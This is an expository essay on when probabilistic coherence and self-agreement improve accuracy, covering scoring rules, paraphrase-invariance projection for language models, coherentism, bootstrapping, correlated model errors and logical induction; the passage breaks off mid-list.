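Whether removing an inconsistency improves accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. Patrick Maher objected that Joyce's conditions exclude the plain distance between a probability and the truth, which seems a natural measure of inaccuracy. Under plain distance Vera's repair gains nothing, because her total error on a rainy A-day is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 before and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 after. Incoherent probabilities can even have a lower total error than coherent ones. If exactly one of three equally likely possibilities is true, giving each a probability of 0 produces a total error of 1, while giving each a third produces 4/3. The usual answer to Maher is that plain distance is a poor measure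 of accuracy because it also rewards forecasters for exaggerating. That seems right, but it means that the argument depends on the case for proper scoring rules.

### What the repair is worth to Vera

When the forecasts for a statement and its negation sum to 1 + g, replacing them with the nearest pair that sums to 1 changes each by g/2 and reduces the total squared error by exactly g²/2. Removing a gap of 0.2 reduces the error by 0.02, but removing a gap of 0.05, the largest that the JevBench tests allow, reduces it by only about 0.001.

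Vera could also become coherent by keeping either her rain forecasts or her dry forecasts and changing the others to match.

| Forecasts | A-days (rain, dry) | Expected total error | B-days (rain, dry) | Expected total error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera's own | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Nearest repair | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Keep the rain forecasts | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
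| Keep the dry forecasts | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Keeping the rain forecasts makes Vera coherent but less accurate, because it discards what she knows about the kind of day. Keeping the dry forecasts is the best repair in the table, but she can't tell from her numbers which set to keep. The nearest repair falls between the two and achieves half the improvement available to someone with the rainfall records.

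The guarantee also covers very few coherent forecasts. On a B-day, only rain forecasts between about 0.194 and 0.223, with matching dry forecasts, beat Vera's pair whether or not it rains. The better pair of 0.1 and 0.9 lies outside that range. Its total error on a rainy day is 1.62, against Vera's 1.30, so choosing it makes sense only if there is reason to think that B-days are usually dry.

Vera was calibrated on both questions before the repair, but she no longer is. She now says 0.4 for rain on A-days, when it rains half the time, and 0.2 on B-days, when it rains one time in ten. Her calibration error rises from 0 to 0.01 on each question. But her rain forecasts now distinguish A-days from B-days, which raises their resolution from 0 to 0.04. Her Brier score for rain improves from 0.21 to 0.18, while her score for dry weather worsens slightly, from 0.17 to 0.18. The theorem guarantees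 a better total score, but not a better score on every question. It also doesn't cover calibration, which she could restore only by comparing her new forecasts with the weather.

Otto, who always says 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for dry, gains nothing from the repair because his forecasts are already coherent. If he said 0.8 and 0.3 instead, the repair would change them to 0.75 and 0.25, and his expected total error over the season would fall from 0.83 to 0.825. If he learned that it rains on 30% of days and forecast 0.3 and 0.7, it would fall to 0.42. The guaranteed gain depends on how inconsistent a forecaster's beliefs are with one another, but most of Otto's error comes from how far his forecasts are from the truth.

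### Making a model answer paraphrases alike

Mohri and colleagues apply the same geometry to language models. Here, a model is coherent if it is invariant, meaning that it gives the same answer probabilities for every wording of a question. Their method projects the original model onto the invariant models in some allowed class, which means it picks the closest one.

To measure closeness they use a Bregman divergence, a generalised squared distance. Take any smooth convex function F, one whose graph curves upwards, and draw its tangent at q. The divergence from q to p is the height of the graph above that tangent at p:

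$$B_F(p \,\|\, q) = F(p) - F(q) - \nabla F(q)\cdot(p-q).$$

If F is the sum of squares, the Bregman divergence is the squared Euclidean distance. If F is the negative entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to a score that penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the truth. Unlike a distance, a Bregman divergence can change when p and q are swapped.

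Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 when a user asks "Will it rain today?" and 0.6 when the wording is "Is rain coming today?", and both wordings are equally common. With squared distance, the closest invariant model gives the average, 0.4, for both. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the closest invariant model gives the geometric average, which is about 0.38 after rescaling.

Now write $\pi_0$ for the original model, $\hat\pi$ for its projection and $\pi^*$ for the ideal model. The main theorem, averaged over all prompts, is

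$$B_F(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\le\; B_F(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0) - B_F(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

This is the last line of de Finetti's proof again, with the ideal model's answer in place of the truth. If the ideal answer to both wordings is 0.5, the mean squared error on "yes" falls from 0.05 to 0.01. If it is 0.9, the error falls from 0.29 to 0.25. The gain in both cases is 0.04, the square of half the gap between the original answers, so we can calculate it without knowing the ideal answer. As with Vera, an individual answer can still get worse. If the ideal answer is 0.6, the original answer to the second wording was exactly right, and removing the inconsistency moves it away from the ideal.

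The theorem assumes that the ideal model is itself invariant and belongs to the allowed class. If the second wording were really "Will there be a chance of rain today?" and the model's 0.2 and 0.6 were both correct, the projection would make both wrong. Somebody has to know that two questions have the same answer before making a model treat them alike, and the model's outputs alone can't establish this. The class must also be convex, meaning that any blend of two allowed models' probabilities is allowed too. Neural networks of a fixed size do not generally form a convex class, and ordinary training may not find the closest model in any case. The work is purely theoretical and does not test how much of the guarantee holds in practice.

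Mohri and colleagues show what happens when the ideal model is only roughly invariant. D is the divergence between the projection and the original model, and ε is the divergence between the ideal model and its own nearest invariant version. With squared distance, the projection is sure to help if ε is less than a quarter of D. In the rain example, this condition holds if the ideal answers to the two wordings differ by less than 0.2, half the gap between the model's original answers.

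For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the allowance is much smaller. The general condition requires a lower limit on every probability, and if that limit is 0.01, ε must be less than D/40,000. When the condition fails, the projection may well still help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In either case, D can be computed from the model, while ε depends on the unknown ideal.

Working from a sample of prompts weakens the guarantee further. The basic result for samples guarantees an improvement only if incoherence accounts for more than half of the original model's divergence from the ideal, plus a margin for sampling error. Stronger assumptions about the divergence remove that requirement and leave only a penalty that shrinks as the sample grows. A model that is nearly, but not strictly, invariant still keeps part of the guaranteed gain, provided its remaining inconsistency is small compared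 with what it started with.

### Better by which measure?

Each of these guarantees is for one chosen divergence. Mohri and colleagues show that a natural attempt to improve a model by every reasonable measure with a single projection can fail. That attempt is to choose the invariant model whose largest divergence from the original, over all the measures, is as small as possible.

In their counterexample, a model is certain of answer 1 under one wording of a question and certain of answer 2 under the other. The allowed models give answer 1 a probability of at most a half. One measure puts a heavy weight M on errors about answer 1 under the first wording, and the other puts the same weight on errors about answer 2 under the second wording. The compromise between the two measures gives each answer a probability of one half under both wordings. If the ideal model is certain of answer 2, the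 original model is exactly right where the second measure puts its heavy weight, while the compromise is off by a half. By that measure, the original model's divergence from the ideal is 1 and the compromise's is (3 + M)/8, which is larger whenever M is above 5.

Averaging the model's answers to the two wordings, weighted by how common each wording is, improves the model by every jointly convex divergence at once, including squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two impossibility theorems limit what else can be achieved. If the measures include enough weighted versions of squared distance, the average is the only invariant model that could improve on the original by all of them, so if the average is outside the allowed class, no allowed invariant model can. If the measures also include a divergence that isn't jointly convex, no invariant model can guarantee an improvement in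 every case.

### Is coherence necessary for provable improvement?

Mohri and colleagues make the stronger claim that coherence is "in a formal sense" necessary for provable self-improvement. They prove that any method with a similar guarantee must in effect be a projection onto a "coherence-like" set. If the guarantee must hold for a family of divergences, the method must sort prompts into fixed groups and give every prompt in a group the same answer distribution.

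This necessity is weaker than it sounds, because the coherence-like set is defined by grouping prompts to which the method gives the same answers. The prompts in a group need not be paraphrases or have anything else in common that a reader would recognise as coherence.

The main theorem also supports other ways to improve accuracy, because it holds for projection onto any closed convex set that contains the ideal model. Suppose a model's developers know that the chance of rain in a certain desert is never above 0.5. They can lower every higher forecast to 0.5, and the squared distance to the ideal cannot increase. A model that answered 0.2 and 0.6 to two wordings would now answer 0.2 and 0.5, which is closer to the truth but still not invariant. The guarantee requires a true constraint on the ideal answers. Invariance under paraphrase is an unusually useful one, because people can often tell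 that two questions mean the same thing without knowing the answer to either. But knowing this is still knowing something about the ideal answers, and the proof assumes it.

### Making human forecasts coherent

Researchers have applied the nearest-repair idea to people, calling it "coherentization". Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked forecasters for extra probability judgements about events related to the one of interest. They used these to adjust each person's forecasts, then averaged the forecasts across people, giving more weight to those who had been more coherent. In data from two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

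Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared two groups of intelligence analysts from the same cohort. One group had just been trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique in which analysts check each piece of evidence against every hypothesis, and the other had no training in it. Both groups judged the probabilities of alternative hypotheses in a task with answers that follow from Bayes's rule. The untrained group was slightly more accurate and more coherent. Making each analyst's probabilities sum to 1 and then pooling the analysts cut the average absolute error by 61%.

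These effects are large, but de Finetti's theorem doesn't explain all of them. Pooling reduces error even among perfectly coherent people, because their individual mistakes partly cancel. Giving coherent people more weight can also reduce error, but only if they tend to know more, which no theorem guarantees. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* analysed nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than an unweighted version. Both versions were adjusted towards coherence, so the extra accuracy came from the weighting.

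Giving more weight to the more coherent forecaster can make a combined forecast less accurate. An equal mixture of Vera's repaired forecasts and Otto's has a Brier score of about 0.26. Giving Otto, who is more coherent, twice Vera's weight worsens the score to 0.31.

### Does incoherence cost people anything?

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) doubt that coherence deserves its standing as a test of rationality. They searched for evidence that incoherence harms people. In 107 articles on circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), they found no case of anyone being repeatedly exploited. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, only four tested whether the reversals cost money. In those four, people soon learned to avoid the reversals or lost less from them. In one experiment,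 the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading against the participants. They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of harm and received ten studies, one of which they thought worth a closer look.

Most of this evidence concerns preferences, while the dominance theorem is about beliefs. Arkes and colleagues also point out that a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm doesn't show it is harmless, since few people have looked and null results are hard to publish.

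Their best example does concern beliefs. A person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives 1% to the opposite, is coherent. Someone who gives 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS and 1% to its not doing so is incoherent, but far closer to the truth. Squared error supports their view that accuracy matters more here. The coherent person's total error is 1.96 out of a possible 2, and repairing the other person's incoherence would reduce that person's error by about 0.00004.

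Arkes and colleagues also argue that people can't achieve full coherence. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances has 3,000 beliefs and about 4.5 million pairs to compare. At one second per pair, the comparisons would take about 156 eight-hour days. Arkes and colleagues say more than six years, apparently by mistake. Comparing pairs would also miss some inconsistencies. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election, giving each a probability of 0.5 is consistent for any two of them but not for all three. Checking whole networks of beliefs is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method can do it quickly in every large case.

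Arkes and colleagues knew of only one study that compared coherence with accuracy in beliefs that bear on a serious decision. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about prostate cancer screening. They checked whether each person's estimates of the base rate, the test's error rates and the probability of cancer after a positive result were consistent under Bayes's rule, and compared them with the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

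This result is consistent with the dominance theorem, which compares a person's beliefs with a repaired version of the same beliefs. The inconsistent people among the 125 could each have become slightly more accurate by repairing their beliefs, but the consistent people knew no more about screening, on average, than they did. The result counts against trusting people because they are coherent on a subject like this one. Coherence probably tracks accuracy better in tasks like the intelligence analysts', where all the necessary facts are provided and the main difficulty is combining them correctly. Estimating how often a medical test fails requires facts that a person may not know, and an economist's wrong estimate can be perfectly consistent with their other estimates.

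## When is agreement among a system's own outputs evidence of truth?

The consistent economists in Berg's study knew no more about cancer screening than the inconsistent ones. But consistency can be good evidence when the consistent statements come from separate sources. Suppose two witnesses to a road accident both tell a judge that the light was red. Each is right 80% of the time on such questions, and before hearing them the judge thought red and green equally likely.

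Suppose a judge thinks a light was equally likely to have been red or green, and two witnesses who are each right 80% of the time both say it was red. If the witnesses are independent, both say "red" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 when the light was red, and with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when it was green. Red is now 16 times as likely as green, so the judge should be about 94% confident that it was red. If the second witness only repeats the first, both say "red" with probability 0.8 when it was red and 0.2 when it was green, so she should be 80% confident, as with one witness. If each witness is right only half the time, their agreement is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 50%.

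"Independent" here means independent given the truth, so once we know the colour of the light, what one witness said doesn't change the probability of what the other says. Copying breaks this independence, but so does low sun that makes a green light look red to everybody at the corner, even if the witnesses have never met. Dependence can also be partial. If there is an even chance that the second witness copied the first and otherwise judged for herself, their agreement brings the judge's probability to 0.86.

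### Ten answers from one model

Several answers sampled from one language model are more like one witness answering the same question repeatedly than like several independent witnesses. For example, a model might answer questions that each have two possible answers, giving the right answer with probability 0.8 each time on 70% of them and the wrong answer with probability 0.8 each time on the other 30%. A single sample is then right 62% of the time. If ten independent witnesses, each right 62% of the time, all agreed, their answer would be right with probability 0.99, but when ten samples from this model agree, the answer is right with probability only 0.70.

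The ten samples are independent given the model's own probabilities, but not given the truth, because a mistaken leaning affects all of them. Drawing more samples gives a more exact estimate of which answer the model favors, but it cannot correct the roughly 30% of questions on which the majority answer is wrong. The majority answer is still right more often than a single sample, on nearly 70% of questions compared with 62%, and that gain matters for the majority-vote training discussed later.

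In this example, agreement is equally high on the questions the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If a real model agrees with itself more often when it is right, its agreement is evidence of truth, but testing this requires questions with known answers.

### Can coherence justify beliefs from scratch?

Coherentists about justification give agreement a much larger role. They hold that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs, not by a foundation of beliefs that need no support. The view is appealing because it stops a regress. If every belief needs a reason, and every reason needs another, the chain either never ends or goes in a circle. Laurence BonJour answered in 1985 that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, which is justified by being coherent enough, so there is no chain to follow. "Coherence" in this debate means mutual support,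 where each belief is more probable given the others, which is closer to joint predictability than to obeying the laws of probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two old objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a coherent system might have no connection with the world. The alternative systems objection is that any coherent system could be contradicted by another that is just as coherent. For example, two versions of a novel can be equally coherent but name different murderers. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations or memories.

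C. I. Lewis had defended a more modest view in 1946 with an example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He argued that their agreement can be strong evidence because false witnesses have so many stories to choose from. Suppose two witnesses independently pick a culprit from ten equally likely suspects. Each is right only 40% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine. If both pick the same person, there is an 80% chance that person is guilty.

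Lewis thought that each report must have at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour denied this and held that enough agreement among independent witnesses would do. Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Write A for the claim and $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the two reports of it. If the reports are independent given the truth, Bayes's rule gives

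$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{not }A \mid E_1,E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\cdot\frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not }A)}\cdot\frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not }A)} .$$

A report that has no credibility on its own doesn't change the probability of A, so its fraction on the right equals 1. The product of any number of such fractions is also 1. Agreement can therefore only amplify credibility that the individual reports already have.

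Huemer later came to doubt both premises of the argument. Without strict independence, agreement can be evidence even when neither report is evidence on its own. Suppose two witnesses again pick from ten suspects. With probability 0.1 both are honest and know the culprit, and with probability 0.9 both are liars who each name an innocent suspect at random. One report alone leaves the probability that the named person is guilty at 0.1, but if both witnesses name the same person, that probability rises to 0.5. The reports aren't independent given who the culprit is, because each is a clue to whether the other witness is honest.

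This depends on knowing that liars would scatter their accusations, so it isn't the creation of evidence from nothing that BonJour wanted. If the liars had agreed on one innocent suspect, the matching reports would leave the probability at 0.1. Agreement is evidence only if we know something about how the sources go wrong. Other coherentists reject the probabilistic setting. Ted Poston, for instance, argues that the result doesn't carry over to theories on which beliefs cohere by explaining one another.

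### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

Grant Lewis his little bit of credibility. It seems natural that, other things being equal, a more coherent set of reports is then more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this. Their results rest on four assumptions:

- The reports are independent given the facts.
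- Each report raises the probability of what it reports.
- The comparison holds the reliability of the witnesses fixed.
- The degree of coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements reported, and not on who reports them.

Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three statements. Which set is more probable depends on how reliable the witnesses are, so any measure that ranks one set above the other is wrong at some level of reliability. Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who say the same thing, and varies the prior probability of what they say.

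Two witnesses pick the same person from a line-up of ten, and two others both say that a traffic light was red rather than green. Each witness either knows the answer or guesses at random. If each has a 50% chance of knowing, the probability that the witnesses are right is 0.93 for the line-up and 0.90 for the light. If each has only a 10% chance of knowing, it is 0.33 for the line-up and 0.60 for the light. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the statements are true together by the product of their separate probabilities, which gives 10 for the line-up and 2 for the light. It therefore ranks the line-up higher however reliable the witnesses are, which is correct when they are fairly reliable but wrong when they are not. Another popular measure, the overlap between the statements, avoids this mistake only because it gives every case of complete agreement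 the same value.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about what to hold fixed. Olsson lets the prior probability of the statements vary, and that variation accounts for much of the result in the example above. Bovens and Hartmann also hold it fixed and still get their result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that holding ever more things fixed would eventually make coherence lead to truth by definition. Other philosophers accept the theorems and look for a weaker link between coherence and truth. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, by almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. That makes coherence a useful rule of thumb when the sources are independent and somewhat credible, but those conditions are in doubt when all the reports come from one system.

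### Counting evidence twice

Treating a copy as a second witness is double counting, which raises confidence without any new evidence. Suppose a piece of evidence favours a claim by 3 to 1. Starting from even odds, it raises the probability of the claim to 0.75. Counting it a second time multiplies the odds by 3 again, giving 9 to 1, or 0.9. Counting it a third time gives 27 to 1, or 0.96.

A system can count the same evidence twice without anyone being careless. Belief propagation, an algorithm Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, calculates probabilities in a network of linked statements by passing messages along the links. The message from one statement to a neighbour combines all the evidence that has reached the first statement, except what came from that neighbour. This exclusion stops evidence from going straight back to the neighbour and being counted again. If the network has no loops,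 evidence can't return by another route either, and the final probabilities are exact.

In a network with loops, a message can return to its sender by another route. For example, three statements, A, B and C, might be linked in a ring so that all three must be true or all three must be false. If the only outside evidence favours A by 3 to 1, the correct probability for each statement is 0.75. A's message travels through B and C back to A, while a copy travels the other way. When both return, the algorithm treats them as new evidence and multiplies them with A's original evidence, so A's odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1. After the next lap the odds are 243 to 1, and the probability continues towards 1.

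Weaker links reduce the echo but don't remove it. If each link favours agreement over disagreement by only 9 to 1, the messages settle, but they give A a probability of 0.94, while the correct value is still 0.75. In both versions the algorithm favours the right side but gives it too high a probability. Yair Weiss proved in 2000 that on a network of yes-or-no statements with a single loop, the algorithm always puts each probability on the correct side of one half. Networks with several loops have no such guarantee. Engineers still use "loopy" belief propagation, most famously to decode messages sent over noisy channels, where the loops tend to be long and the echoes weak.

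### What a system can't learn from itself

Information theory sets a general limit on what reprocessing can achieve. The mutual information between two quantities, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Settling an evenly balanced yes-or-no question takes one bit. A witness who is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits about the traffic light. A second independent witness raises the total to 0.46 bits, but a second who copies the first leaves it at 0.28. If a messenger carries the first witness's report and reverses it one time in ten, only 0.17 bits get through.

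The data-processing inequality says that no messenger can do better than the witness. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

If a language model trains only on its own outputs, it contains no more information about the true answer to a question after training than it did before. This follows from the data processing inequality. Sampling the outputs at random makes no difference, since random numbers carry no information about the answer. The inequality stops applying once somebody who knows something about the answer picks which outputs to train on, because those choices also carry information into the model.

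A related rule governs confidence. A rational reasoner's expected future belief equals her present belief. In symbols, if e runs over everything she might learn,

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(A \mid e) = P(A),$$

because each term on the left is the probability that A and e are both true, and these add up to P(A). Before hearing the first witness, the judge expects to move to 0.8 or to 0.2 with equal probability, which averages 0.5. If she expected to be more confident after hearing him, whatever he said, she should be more confident already. Philosophers discuss a close relative of this rule under the name of Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle. It has exceptions, as Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, explains, for example when someone expects to forget part of her evidence.

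Under the rule, the judge can still expect the testimony to make her more accurate, as long as she can't say in advance which way it will move her belief. Her expected Brier score falls from 0.25 before the testimony to 0.16 after it.

Thinking can still be useful under both results. Whether 8,633 is prime follows from the number itself, so in information theory its factors, 89 and 97, add no information. Yet someone may well not know the answer until they do the division. The data-processing inequality limits what a perfect reasoner could extract and doesn't account for the computation needed. Under the expected-belief rule, calculating wouldn't change an ideal reasoner's belief, because she already gives "8,633 is prime" a probability of 0. A limited reasoner might give it 0.2 and move to 0 after a minute's arithmetic. This is logical uncertainty, and computation can reduce it without any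 new observation. But no amount of computation would tell Vera about a third kind of day that neither her rain forecasts nor her dry forecasts reflect.

### The driver and her fuel gauge

In 2000, Jonathan Vogel published the standard example of what philosophers call bootstrapping, the practice of concluding that a source is reliable from its own outputs alone. Roxanne drives a car whose fuel gauge is reliable, though she has no reason to think so. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every day, collects a perfect record of matches, and concludes that the gauge is reliable without ever looking in the tank.

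Vogel aimed the case at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. By that standard each of Roxanne's beliefs about the tank is justified, and the rest of her reasoning seems to follow. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem arises for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the believer has reason to think the source is reliable.

Suppose the tank is equally likely to be at any of five levels each day, and Roxanne thinks the gauge is equally likely to be always right or to be broken and pointing at random. A working gauge and a broken one are then equally likely to produce any given series of readings, so ten days of readings leave the probability that the gauge works at 0.5. If she mistakenly counts each day's "match" as an observed success, however, she multiplies the odds by 5 every day and ends at almost 10 million to 1.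 A single dipstick check that agreed with the gauge would properly raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.83, and a mismatch would show that the gauge was broken.

Titelbaum calls Roxanne's method a "no-lose investigation" because she knows beforehand that it will support the gauge if the gauge is reliable and can't count against it if it isn't. He compares her with a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and by inventing convincing ones if not. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are true. For degrees of belief, the expected-belief rule already forbids such inquiries, because a probability that may rise but can't fall will on average end above its starting point. Titelbaum shows that the corresponding rule about justification is too weak to exclude them, since Roxanne knows only that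 she will get support *if* the gauge is reliable.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) breaks Roxanne's reasoning into steps to find where it first goes wrong. Her belief about the tank on the first day supports the belief that the gauge was right that day. Ten beliefs of that kind support the belief that the gauge has a flawless record, which in turn supports the belief that it is reliable. Anyone who accepts the first belief but rejects the conclusion has to reject a step in between, and each step looks hard to deny. Barnett's own answer is that Roxanne should not have trusted an untested gauge about the tank in the first place. That answer raises an old sceptical worry, because if every source needs checking before use, no source is available for the first check. James Van Cleve has argued that any theory strict enough to stop bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

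Jonathan Weisberg rejects the last step. His No Feedback principle is roughly that beliefs inferred from some data can't be reused as premises to give a conclusion more support than the data alone would give it. Roxanne inferred the fuel levels from the readings, and the readings alone don't support the gauge's reliability, so comparing the two can't support it either. In his PhilArchive abstract, Weisberg likens the error to generalising from a small or biased sample. Douven and Kelp reply in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) that his ban is too broad and that more modest restrictions would rule out Roxanne's reasoning.

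The more a language model's grades of its own answers rest on the same mistaken beliefs as the answers, the weaker they are as evidence that the answers are true. The grades are better evidence when checking an answer uses different knowledge from producing it, or takes less work. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 to check that they are factors of 8,633 is easier than finding those factors.

### How often do language models share errors?

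One natural remedy is to ask a different model, which helps more if different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards: 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

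When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

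Shared training data may partly explain why models give the same wrong answers, but some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because accurate models would then agree on the right answer and be marked wrong together. A tempting wrong option weakens agreement as evidence as much as shared training data does.

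The measure leaves out how often two models miss the same questions, which also affects how strongly their agreement indicates a right answer. Consider two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions. If they err independently and pick wrong options at random, a shared answer is right with probability 0.94. If they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, this falls to 0.90. If they also tend to miss the same questions, so that both are wrong on 20% of them rather than the 9% expected if they erred independently, it falls to 0.83. Agreement still raises the probability above the 0.70 for one model alone, but by only about half as much as it would if the models were independent.

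Many of the models in the study, such as Llama 3.1 and 3.2, date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. The link between accuracy and shared errors gives no reason to expect newer models to be more independent. In concurrent work, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that also includes the probabilities models give to each option.

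Shared errors also distort grading. Developers often use one model to judge another, and in Kim and colleagues' test the judge marked an answer correct when it matched the judge's own. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. For example, suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and a weaker model is right on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. If their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, they agree on another 12% of questions, so the judge scores the weaker model at 72%. At the same match rate, a stronger model that is right on 90%, including everything the judge gets right, would score only 86%. Kim and colleagues recommend correcting the error rates for each pair of model and judge, using questions with known answers.

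## Can a reasoner become coherent and calibrated by thinking alone?

A system can go back to a question and think for longer, but whether this helps depends on the question. Suppose a computer is about to print "even" or "odd". If its program reports a coin toss that nobody has seen, thinking longer won't reveal the answer. If the program reports whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even, anyone who knows this can work out the answer, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016). Before calculating it, they might give "even" a probability of 0.5 in both cases, but only their uncertainty about pi is logical uncertainty, which calculation alone can resolve.

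The laws of probability don't allow a reasoner to assign 0.5 to the claim that a particular digit of pi is even. If the digit is even, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is even". A coherent reasoner never gives a statement a higher probability than something it implies, so she has to be as sure that the digit is even as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. Full coherence about arithmetic requires knowing the result of every calculation in advance, which no computer program can do.

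### Why coherence in the limit is too weak

A more modest demand is that a reasoner's probabilities eventually become coherent. Suppose a very slow program prints either 0 or 1 for each number it receives. A reasoner could give 100% to both "it prints 0 for the number 7" and "it prints 1 for the number 7" until the program finishes, then switch to the right answer. If she treats every such question this way, her beliefs about them are coherent in the limit. But until the program finishes, her total squared error on the pair is 1. Anyone who noticed that the two claims exclude each other could halve that error without running the program, by giving each claim 50%.

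Before 2016, researchers had several ways of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, but each had a shortcoming. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed building a random theory. His procedure draws a random computer program, with short programs more likely than long ones, and reads its output as a list of mathematical claims. It keeps the claims if they are consistent with the axioms and with everything kept so far, discards them otherwise, and repeats forever. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the theory. These probabilities are coherent, and a program can approximate them ever more closely. But *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) objects that such an approximation can give a claim any probability until it finds a proof.

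Marcus Hutter and his co-authors wanted beliefs that generalise. In their 2013 proposal, a reasoner's confidence in a law such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" approaches certainty as the cases she has checked approach all cases. Will Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no program can approximate beliefs that generalise in this way, are at least weakly coherent, and never give probability 0 or 1 to a statement that the axioms leave open.

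A third approach aimed to match probabilities to frequencies. Garrabrant and another group of co-authors devised the Benford test, which involves estimating the probability that each number in a sequence begins with the digit 1, when the numbers are far too large to compute. Benford's law, a regularity in the leading digits of many kinds of numbers, suggests log₁₀ 2, or about 30%. Their algorithm's probabilities converge to that figure, provided that no fast program can tell the sequence of true and false claims from tosses of a coin with that bias. But the guarantee covers only one sequence of claims at a time, and it doesn't make the probabilities of related claims consistent with one another.

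*Inductive Coherence* requires the probabilities of related claims to fit together before the claims are proved. It applies to sequences of claims that a program can write out quickly, even if each claim is very hard to prove, and it sets three conditions. The probability of a contradiction must converge to 0. If each claim in a sequence provably implies the next, the reasoner's probability for the nth claim at stage n must converge. And if, for every n, exactly one of the nth claims in three sequences is provably true, the sum of their probabilities at stage n must approach 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditions extend from three claims to any fixed number, and that they imply coherence in the limit. The conditions rule out the reasoner who gives both answers 100%, but they don't require probabilities to match frequencies. Someone who gave 0.91 to "the digit is 7" and 0.01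 to each of the other nine digits, at every distant place in pi, would satisfy the requirement that the ten probabilities sum to 1.

### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction achieves both coherence and calibration by weakening the ban on Dutch books. On each day n, for every mathematical sentence φ, the reasoner publishes a price between $0 and $1 for a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. She has to buy or sell tickets at that price, $P_n(\phi)$, which is also her probability for φ on that day.

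A separate program, the deductive process, adds theorems to a public list day by day and never removes any. For example, the list on day n might contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

The reasoner's opponents are traders. A trader is a betting strategy that turns the history of prices, including today's, into an order such as "buy three tickets on φ and sell two on ψ". It has to obey two restrictions:

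- It must work out its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
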